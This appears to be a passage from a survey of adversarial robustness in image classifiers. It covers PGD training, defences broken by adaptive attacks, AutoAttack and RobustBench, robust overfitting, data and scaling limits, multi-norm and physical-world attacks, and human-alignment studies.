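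Network size mattered more than in ordinary training. A simple boundary may separate the pictures of two classes but cut through the small box of allowed perturbations around each picture, and avoiding all the boxes takes a more complicated one. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every picture, though networks of the same size became accurate with ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, the group used a network whose layers were ten times as wide as those in the standard design.

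Handwritten digits were much easier. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, their MNIST network got 89.3% of the test digits right against PGD with 100 steps and 20 random starts.

The group also checked whether PGD was missing worse perturbations. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test pictures. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based method would find much worse points than PGD does, and they wrote of networks with "guaranteed" robustness. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. By the 3/N rule from the noise tests, 100,000 runs without an outlier show that fewer than about 0.003% of random starts lead to one. This is weak evidence about a search that chooses its starts or directions differently.

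### Training against a weak search

A weak inner search can leave a network with no real robustness. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the fast gradient sign method at a large budget, the networks learned to handle only the narrow range of perturbations that a single step produces. They did badly on unaltered pictures and had no robustness against PGD. At small budgets the loss is nearly linear, so a single step ends near the point PGD would find, and single-step training works reasonably well.

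Na and colleagues combined one-step training with pictures altered to fool an earlier network. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept about 15% accuracy under a strong attack with a budget of 0.015, roughly half the usual one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) report in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training against PGD gives more than 70% accuracy at the same 0.015 budget.

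Weak searches also make classifiers look more robust in tests than they are. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier report of 70% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, with each value allowed to change by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of just over 0.5 are enough to turn every picture into the same grey square, which would leave any classifier guessing and unable to reach 70%.

### Defences that fell to better searches

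Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at the 2018 machine learning conference ICLR. Each was presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof that it could. Seven of them seemed strong mainly because they distorted the gradient that the attacks followed. The group broke six of these completely and one partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, was based on the linear explanation of 2014. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, which was intended to stop small changes from adding up. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it is and occasionally flips a digit, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to search in. The designers built a special search for this encoding, used it both to train and to test the network, and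 reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget.

Athalye and colleagues ran the network as designed but calculated the gradient as if each digit rose gradually instead of jumping. Accuracy with thermometer encoding fell to 30% for the network that had adversarial training and to zero for the one that did not. They list 47% for adversarial training alone. Adding the encoding made the result worse because the network had trained against a search that rarely found the worst points.

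The designers' own results had contained a warning. Pictures altered to fool a different network reduced the accuracy to 67%, lower than the 80% under the direct attack. An attacker with full access can also use transferred pictures, so a direct attack that does worse than transfer must be missing alterations that work. Athalye and colleagues list other such signs: a single step works better than many, random sampling finds failures that the gradient search misses, or an attack with no limit on its size still fails on some pictures.

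Another defence resized each picture by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered it computationally impossible to search over many more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over random choices at each step.

They could not reduce the accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. They point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does.

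After 2018, nearly everyone who proposed a defence also tried to design an attack against it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences accepted at three leading conferences, most of which had been tested in this way, and defeated them all with existing techniques. The defences' designers had typically reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering what kind of attack the new one required.

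One of the defences keeps only the largest tenth of the numbers in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which numbers are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and an attacker cannot use its slope at one point to predict how it will change nearby. Its designers had reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the general slope at each step by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations, and 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, adversarial training had failed because the search used during training could not reliably find damaging changes against this design.

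Another defence, which Roth and colleagues reported in 2019, used altered pictures' sensitivity to random noise to detect them, and caught 71.4%. Malik and colleagues later found the same sensitivity in vision encoders. Tramèr and colleagues searched for alterations that matched all ten scores to those of an ordinary picture from another class, rather than pushing the wrong label's score as high as possible. They also required the scores to stay similar under noise. The resulting pictures fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of them, although it still raised false alarms on some ordinary pictures. Sensitivity to noise was therefore a property of the pictures that standard attacks happen to produce, not of all altered pictures.

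One of the thirteen defences relied on random draws and misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same unaltered picture repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

### A standard attack and a public ranking

These episodes made it hard to compare defences, because each group had tested its own network with its own attack. The common response is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks in turn, including improved versions of PGD, and needs no tuning. A picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly after all four. The website RobustBench ranks published networks by this measure. By July 2026 its main CIFAR-10 list, for changes of up to 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, held 98 networks.

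A fixed attack prevents careless testing, but it can't adapt to an unusual design, and Tramèr and colleagues had just concluded that adapting an attack always takes human judgement. Wang (2026) still faces this difficulty in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, which proposes an extra component for adversarially trained networks. Wang warns that the component disrupts gradients, so a naive test would overstate its benefit, and therefore also runs AutoAttack on several smoother stand-ins for the network.

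Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, raise two further objections. The first is that RobustBench uses a single budget for each norm. A network's robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy at a budget of zero and falls as the budget grows, and which of two networks is more accurate can depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget for l2 perturbations on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

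They also object that AutoAttack doesn't show how close it came to the worst case, so a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. They suggest running a large pool of attacks that each look for the smallest change that fools the network. Every success gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, and the lowest limit for each picture is the best estimate available. They then selected small combinations of attacks that nearly match the results of the whole pool. For l-infinity perturbations, these matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences not used in the selection, and for l2 on 12 of 13, with 4,000 passes through the network per picture instead of up to 7,566. This tightens the estimate, but an attack that nobody has thought of may still do better.

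### Robust on the training pictures, less so on new ones

Adversarial training stalled near 50% on CIFAR-10 even when the search for the worst change was good, mainly because robustness on the training pictures carries over poorly to test pictures. A better search can reveal that a network is weaker than it seemed, but it doesn't explain the stall.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a large network against PGD until it classified practically all the training pictures correctly under attack. It classified only 47% of test pictures correctly under attack, compared with about 87% when they were unaltered. The network was big enough and the training worked, but about half of the robustness was specific to the 50,000 pictures it had seen.

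Long training makes this worse. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test pictures, or at least don't get worse, long after they have fitted the training set. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks on test pictures peaked shortly after the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight changes. It then declined, while the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. They call this *robust overfitting*. The table gives robust accuracy at its peak and at the end of training. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

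| Pictures | Budget | Peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255, l-infinity | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, l-infinity | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128/255, l2 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, l-infinity | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255, l-infinity | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The remedy is to stop training early. A method called TRADES, which balances the loss on unaltered pictures against stability under attack, had reported 56.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, well above the original adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that this result came from an early point in training. When they stopped the original method early too, with the same network design and the same attack, it reached 57.7%. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the gains that newer methods had claimed over the original.

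Choosing the stopping point by looking at the test pictures would be a form of cheating, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller network and chose the stopping point using 1,000 training pictures they had set aside. The network scored 53.1% on the test set at that point, almost the same as its best score of 53.3%.

Rice and colleagues also tried adding ordinary data augmentation to adversarial training. At the end of training, blanking out squares gave 51.2% and blending pairs of pictures gave 50.9%, both lower than with early stopping alone. Larger networks were more robust at every stage but lost robustness in the same way if training went on. Of the additions, only more pictures clearly helped. The researchers took 500,000 extra small photographs, had an ordinary classifier label them, and reached 59.8% with early stopping.

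### Why robustness needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues had predicted that more data would help, using a problem simple enough to solve exactly. In a version with invented numbers, a picture has 10,000 values. Each value averages +1 or −1 in a fixed pattern for one class, and the other class has the opposite signs. Every value also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5, so a single value is weak evidence of the class.

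A classifier trained on one example can use that example as the weights of a weighted sum. For a new picture from the same class, the shared pattern adds 10,000 to the score, and the noise typically moves it by about 2,600 up or down. The classifier is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time.

An attacker may now change each value by up to 0.5. This is too little to reverse the pattern, but as in the linear explanation of 2014, the attacker can choose the direction of every change to lower the score. The score then falls by 0.5 times the total size of the weights. These weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4, so the score drops by about 20,000 and the answer flips. If the learner instead averages ten examples, much of the noise cancels and the average size shrinks to about 1.5. The attack then lowers the score by only 7,500, and the classifier withstands it more than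 99% of the time.

In general, if there are d values and the noise is about as strong as a learner with one example can tolerate, the number n of examples needed for robustness satisfies

c · ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ · ε²√d

for some constants c and c′. The lower limit holds for every possible learning method, including any neural network. Its proof uses the same perturbation for all pictures in a class, so it also covers an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier except the training examples.

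Photographs are very different from the data in this problem, and the constants are unknown, so we can't use the formula to calculate how many pictures CIFAR-10 would need. It does show that a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy can be too small for learning a robust classifier, even when one exists. Experiments also suggested that robustness requires more data. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on increasingly large parts of SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, clean accuracy levelled off long before robust accuracy did.

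The theory also suggests why MNIST was so much easier. Its pixels are nearly all black or white, so a network can undo a moderate change by rounding each one. Adding a rounding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed, but the same layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

Many of the extra pictures don't need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into how often the network is wrong on unaltered pictures and how often a perturbation changes its answer. Only the first part requires labels. But more data may never fully close the gap between performance on training pictures and on new ones. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that some networks can fit attacked training pictures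 almost perfectly and still do well on new ones if the classes are well separated, but that some gap is inevitable.

### Hundreds of millions of synthetic pictures

Since about 2021, the extra pictures have mostly come from image generators, which can produce new aeroplanes and frogs in the style of CIFAR-10 without limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss on attacked test pictures:

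L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

In this formula, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as networks grow and the second shrinks as the training set grows, but E remains no matter how large both become. In the full version, B and E are higher when the synthetic pictures look less like real ones.

The formula suggested that earlier record holders had used too few pictures and networks that were too large. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, using the same amount of computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and reached 70.69%. A larger network, trained on 500 million samples of which one in eight was a real CIFAR-10 picture, set a new record of 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Another network, trained only on synthetic pictures, reached 71.7%, although the generators of those pictures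 had learned from CIFAR-10.

This is a large improvement on the 45.8% of 2017, but training a model to sort 32-by-32-pixel pictures into ten classes took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The inner search accounts for part of this, since its ten attack steps multiply the computation in each round of training by about nine. Based on the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues expect robust accuracy to level off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic pictures that match real ones perfectly. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

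The compute figure is a rough guide at best. It comes from extending a fitted curve to hundreds of millions of times the computation of the largest run. It also assumes one family of networks and one training method, and a more efficient method would have a different curve. The ceiling is uncertain too, because it depends on E, which no experiment came close to reaching.

### Attacked pictures that no longer fit their label

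To find out why accuracy should have a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether people could still classify the attacked pictures. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 pictures that the record network got wrong after AutoAttack altered them. Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%.

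The team counted a picture as still valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures, about 7% of the test set. In some, the object had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people and the network gave the same wrong label, because the attack had made the picture look like another class.

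This is a small study, and its three judges knew what it was about. They were about 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the same pictures unaltered. Since they got roughly 64% of the attacked ones right, they must have missed between 11% and 15% of the unaltered ones. About a third of the errors behind the 90% figure may therefore be ordinary mistakes with tiny, blurry photographs rather than effects of the attack.

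The budget of 8/255 is meant to cover changes that a person would ignore, but attacks on a robust network change what people see in a few per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures. To score 100%, a network would have to answer "horse" for a picture that people see as something else. Excluding these invalid pictures raises the record network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Most of the network's failures are therefore on pictures that people still recognise.

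### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures, and there is a simple argument that some of these extra mistakes are unavoidable. In the previous section's invented example of cats and dogs, using the faint direction v as well as the robust direction u raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. If an attacker can make a change with an l2 norm of 0.05, a classifier that uses only u is still right 83% of the time, but one that uses both is right only about 2% of the time. A classifier that must withstand this attack has to give up most of the information in v about the label, and more data can't restore the lost accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, first posted in 2018, that such a trade-off is inherent and not a result of poor training.

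Papers on robust networks rarely show how much clean accuracy those networks lose, because they compare it only with that of other robust networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary ones. The table gives the most robust network in each ranking and the best clean accuracy of any ordinary network on the same pictures.

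| Pictures and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, l-infinity | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5, l2 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255, l-infinity | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255, l-infinity | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The network ranked first on RobustBench has the same basic design as the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, but Amini and colleagues made it slightly more robust by modifying it after training. It gets 6.4% of unaltered pictures wrong, almost thirteen times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary network. These figures were current in July 2026, but the newest network on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the ranking may not reflect later progress.

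Comparing adversarially trained networks with the best ordinary network exaggerates the effect of adversarial training, because the designs differ. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 networks in the first ranking, Bunzel found the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design. The ordinary networks were more accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points. The gap tends to be smaller under the milder l2 budget, where the most robust network was slightly more accurate than an ordinary one of a closely related design.

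The two accuracies have also risen together. From the 2017 network to the best one in Bunzel's comparison, clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 93.6% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 75.28%, even though the later network faced AutoAttack, a harder test than the PGD attack of 2017. Much of the early loss of clean accuracy must therefore have come from small training sets and limited computation, since more data and computation would not have reduced an inherent trade-off. No one knows how much of the remaining six-point loss is inherent. The smallest loss in the first ranking is 4.3 points, from a hybrid by Bai and colleagues that combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one.

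## Alterations outside the set used in training

Adversarial training lowers the loss only for perturbations in the set Δ chosen beforehand. The best CIFAR-10 network in the previous section classified 75% of attacked pictures correctly when no pixel value changed by more than 8/255. An attacker could ignore that limit and change a few pixels a lot, add fog or put a sticker on the object.

### Every value a little, or four pixels completely

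Many of the experiments below use a third measure of size, the *l1 norm*, which is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. For example, one alteration to the cat picture could change each of its 3,072 values by 8 of the 255 steps. Another could turn four black pixels white, which moves 12 values from 0 to 1.

| Norm | All values by 8/255 | Four pixels from black to white | Common CIFAR-10 budget |
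|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.031 | 1 | 0.031 |
| l2 | 1.74 | 3.46 | 0.5 |
| l1 | 96.4 | 12 | 12 |

The first alteration just fits the l-infinity budget but is eight times over the l1 budget. The second just fits the l1 budget but is 32 times over the l-infinity budget.

A weighted sum shows why a classifier may withstand alterations within an l-infinity budget but not an l1 budget, or the reverse. As in the linear explanation, an l-infinity budget of ε moves the score by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. An l1 budget moves the score most when the changes are concentrated on the values with the largest weights. For example, one classifier might have a single weight of 1 and another 3,072 weights of 0.018, so that the squared weights add up to about 1 in both. Changing every value by 8/255 can move the first score by 0.03 and the second by 1.74. An l1 budget of 12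 can move the first score by 1, since no value can change by more than that, and the second by 0.22.

Attackers can also spread an l1 budget over many input values. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the l1 budget fixed and also limited the change to any single value. They tested 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network. With limits of 32/255 or less, the attacks typically kept 97% of their success. Results varied more for adversarially trained networks.

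### A problem in which one kind of robustness excludes the other

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that the conflict can be complete. In their simplified problem, the label y is +1 or −1, and a picture consists of

- one strong value x₀, which equals y with a fixed probability and −y otherwise;
- d weak values, each of which averages yη and has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

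As an invented example, suppose that x₀ is right 95% of the time, d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. A single weak value is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 or −200, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 98% of the time.

One attacker may change every value by up to 2η, or 0.04. This can turn the weak values' average from 0.02 to −0.02, so that their sum indicates the wrong class, but it changes x₀ by at most 0.04. Another attacker may make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2 (an l1 limit), which is enough to turn x₀ from 1 to −1 but can change the sum of the weak values by only 2 out of 200. A classifier that uses x₀ therefore withstands only the first attack, and one that uses the sum withstands only the second.

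No classifier withstands both. Take a picture of class +1 after the first attack. Its strong value still points to +1, and its weak values look like those of class −1. Now take a picture of class −1 after the second attack. Its strong value points to +1, and its weak values are those of class −1. The two kinds of picture have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier must answer "+1" equally often for both, although this is right for the first kind and wrong for the second. The same holds with the classes exchanged. If A∞ and A₁ are the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks, then

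A∞ + A₁ = 1

The average is 50%, no better than random guessing, and stronger attacks within the same budgets can only lower it. Tramèr and Boneh also proved a slightly weaker version of this result for l-infinity changes combined with rotations and shifts.

They point out that their problem is much simpler than real data, and their measurements on CIFAR-10 show a milder conflict. The alterations could measure at most 4/255 in the l-infinity norm or about 7.8 in the l1 norm. In the last column, the attacker could choose the more damaging kind for each picture.

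| Training | Unaltered | l-infinity | l1 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against l-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Against l1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Against the worse of the two | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The usual l-infinity training gave little protection against l1 changes, but l1 training gave a good deal of protection against l-infinity changes. Training against both lowered accuracy by four or five points compared with training against each separately.

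A network that withstands each kind of change separately may still fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against l-infinity changes, which limit how much any one pixel can change, and against rotations combined with shifts. It classified 65.7% of pictures correctly when the attacker had to choose one kind, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both, such as half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change.

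### Hidden weaknesses on handwritten digits

On MNIST, networks each trained against one type of change classified 91% of digits correctly under l-infinity changes, 79% under l1 changes and 72% under l2 changes. The best network trained against all three types withstood all three on only 52% of digits.

Tramèr and Boneh traced part of the problem to the first layer of the l-infinity network. This network was trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and it had learned to respond strongly only to pixels above 0.3, so no allowed change to the black background could trigger this response. An l1 attacker can push a few background pixels past 0.3, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero and doesn't show which pixels to change. The gradient-based l1 attack therefore left the network's accuracy at 67%, while an attack that tried out changes without using gradients reduced it to 15%. The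 networks trained against all three norms learned to respond in the same way, and they seemed to resist the l1 and l2 attacks during training only because the gradient search was failing.

### Training on several sets at once

Tramèr and Boneh ran a separate search for each norm and then trained on the worst result. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, built a single search that can switch between norms at every step:

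1. From the current perturbation, take one step suited to l-infinity, one suited to l2 and one suited to l1.
2. Cut each result back to the budget for its norm.
3. Keep the one with the highest loss, and repeat from there.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for budgets of 0.03 in the l-infinity norm, 0.5 in the l2 norm and 12 in the l1 norm. They attacked 1,000 test pictures, mostly from ten random starts.

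| Training | Unaltered | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Worst of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against l-infinity | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Against l2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Against l1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Three separate searches, worst result | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Three separate searches, all results | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
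| Single switching search | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with l-infinity training, training with the switching search tripled accuracy against the worst of the three norms. Accuracy was less than three points lower against l-infinity changes and about two points lower on unaltered pictures. The drop on unaltered pictures is larger when compared with the l2 network, which classified 90.2% of them correctly.

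The network trained on l1 changes failed even against l1 changes. It resisted the gradient search used in its training reasonably well, but attacks that don't use gradients fooled it. Tramèr and Boneh had trained a far more robust l1 network with a better search, so the failure came from the weak search rather than the l1 norm.

Later methods have improved on this only modestly. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several networks and chooses how to use them for each picture. On CIFAR-100, it classified 18.2% of pictures correctly under the worst of the three norms, compared with 15.2% for the method of Maini and colleagues. On a version of ImageNet with 100 classes, the figures were 39.7% and 35.8%. Specialised training also still works best within its own norm. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences in each of four norms, the best defence in each norm had been trained on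 that norm.

### Attacks unknown at training time

Adding norms to the training set helps only with attacks that someone has thought of. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues therefore tested networks on attacks absent from their training. They designed four new ones, which alter a picture with JPEG compression, fog, snow or striped noise. The fog and snow resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, except that a gradient search adjusts them to cause errors. The search controls the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, and light snow chosen this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

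They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and scored each against every attack at six strengths. A score of 100 means the network did as well as the best networks trained against that attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks: the four new ones, l1 changes and elastic warping of the picture.

| l-infinity training budget, in steps of 255 | Unaltered | Score against l-infinity | Mean score against the six other attacks |
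|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training also helped against other attacks, and a budget of 4 tripled the mean score. But beyond 8, a larger budget made the networks worse against them. Someone who tested only with l-infinity changes would have picked the network with a budget of 16, which did worse than the one with a budget of 4 in both other columns.

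Training against l2 changes generalised better to other alterations, with a mean score of up to 50.7. It helped substantially against every attack except fog, which fits the earlier finding that training on noise can make classifiers worse on fog. Training against l-infinity and l2 changes together took twice the computation and raised the mean only to 50.9. AugMix, the blend of ordinary alterations described earlier, raised the mean score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without adversarial training. It also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered pictures.

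A larger team later rewrote the paper under the same title. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues designed 18 attacks and chose eight, seven of them new, for a standard ImageNet test. They reported plain accuracy, so these figures look much lower than the scores above. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 1.6% of attacked photographs on average, compared with 10.0% after l-infinity training and 13.9% after l2 training. Both kinds of training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by at least 20 points.

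The gains depended heavily on the attack. L-infinity training raised accuracy from 6.3% to 23.9% against a pattern of rings like wood grain, but only from 0.0% to 0.7% against coloured polygons laid over the picture.

The large network DINOv2 had the best result, averaging 27.7% with no adversarial training. Another large modern network, ConvNeXt-V2, averaged 19.2% even though l-infinity changes of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. Such networks differ from a ResNet-50 in size, design and training pictures, so the comparison doesn't show which of these helped. The results do show that a network can partly resist other attacks without being robust to small pixel changes.

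The two approaches also work together. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined l-infinity training at 4/255 with PixMix, a form of data augmentation. Average accuracy against the unforeseen attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 89.3% to 91.4%.

### Stickers and a printed turtle

An attacker who can't edit the picture file may be able to alter the object in front of the camera. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier for American road signs mistook it for a speed-limit sign in every photograph taken from a standstill, at various distances and angles, and in 84.8% of the tested video frames shot from a moving car. The stickers cover a small part of the sign but change the pixels there by far more than any usual l-infinity budget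 allows.

According to Maini and colleagues, people thought adversarial examples were harmless under realistic conditions until attackers accounted for those conditions when searching for alterations. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) did this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* by averaging the gradient over many simulated viewpoints, distances and kinds of lighting. They 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting surface pattern and took 100 photographs of it from different viewpoints. An ImageNet classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 of them and gave a correct label in 2.

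In both tests, the attackers had full access to a classifier that judged one picture at a time, so one can't apply these percentages to a car that combines images from several cameras over time. The 2026 attacks on commercial image-text models affected newer systems and didn't need such access, but they altered picture files, which is easier than altering an object that someone then photographs.

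### When people change their answer and the classifier doesn't

Adversarial training keeps the label y for every perturbation in the set Δ. If Δ is so large that some perturbations change how people would label the picture, training teaches the network to misclassify those altered pictures.

If someone drew a white bar eight pixels long and one pixel thick to the left from the top of a handwritten 1 in MNIST, many people would read the result as a 7. Because each MNIST pixel is a single value, the l1 norm of this change is 8, which is within the limit of 10 that both Maini and colleagues and Tramèr and Boneh used for MNIST. A network that was perfectly robust within this limit would still have to classify the altered image as a 1.

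Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied this error, called *excessive invariance*, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They altered images of digits, staying within the size limits used by existing defences, until people read a different digit. Robust networks often still gave the original answer. Some of these networks came with correct proofs that their answers would not change within those limits, so they gave wrong answers for the altered digits. Defences against the usual attacks, which exploit the opposite error, made excessive invariance more common.

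A small budget leaves out changes that people would ignore, while a large one includes changes that they would notice and act on. No single budget avoids both errors, because the distance to the nearest picture with a different meaning varies between pictures and between directions. Even 8/255 is too large for a few per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures, which no longer fit their labels after being attacked.

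### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

Adversarial training gives a network no direct guidance about where its decision boundary should run for pictures altered beyond the budget. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks nevertheless classify such pictures as people do. They used *controversial stimuli*, pictures made so that two classifiers confidently give different answers.

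They chose four ImageNet classifiers that had trained against l-infinity changes of 4/255: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. Under AutoAttack, these were right on 42% to 62% of photographs. To make a picture, the researchers picked two of the classifiers, f and g, and two different classes, A for f and B for g. They then adjusted the input of an image generator to make

−ln f(A | x) − ln g(B | x)

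as small as possible, where f(A | x) is the probability that f gives to class A for the picture x. This sum is close to zero only if f is almost certain of A and g is almost certain of B. The generator had learned from ImageNet, which kept the results from looking like static. All of them contained something like an object, though some were hard to describe.

The researchers used eight classes, including "golden retriever", "lion", "race car" and "container ship". The four classifiers form six pairs, and there are 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair. For each of the 336 combinations, the researchers ran the search at least eight times and kept the three pictures on which the two classifiers were most confident in their opposing answers, for a total of 1,008 pictures.

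Sixty people each judged 168 of the pictures, so every picture got ten answers. They saw the two class names, chose one, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The first column of numbers in the table shows how often each classifier predicted a person's choice on pictures made against it.

| Classifier | All answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% | 47.3–55.3% |
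| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% | 46.7–54.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% | 45.3–53.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% | 44.5–52.4% |

Guessing would match a person's choice half the time. The majority answer of the other nine people who saw the picture matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. When people said they were certain, the majority answer matched their choice at least 92.6% of the time, while the classifiers still matched it between 48.0% and 52.6% of the time. A measure that also took confidence into account showed a weak positive match for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L.

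Part of this result follows from how the pictures were made. The two classifiers always choose opposite answers, so each person's choice agrees with exactly one of them. Averaged over the four classifiers, agreement therefore has to be about 50%, however well or badly they match people in general. One classifier could still have done much better than its rivals. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices. None of the four came close to that with real people, so none has boundaries that match people's across these pictures. The experiment can't show how often robust classifiers disagree with people on ordinary photographs, because the search selected the most extreme disagreements.

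It is fairer to compare people with classifiers that played no part in making a picture. When Reznik and colleagues tested each of the four classifiers on pictures made against the other three, it agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, so much of the disagreement was specific to the classifier under attack. They also tested 17 other robust classifiers from RobustBench on all 1,008 pictures. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The way the pictures were made doesn't force this 14-point gap, although they are still pictures on which robust classifiers disagree.

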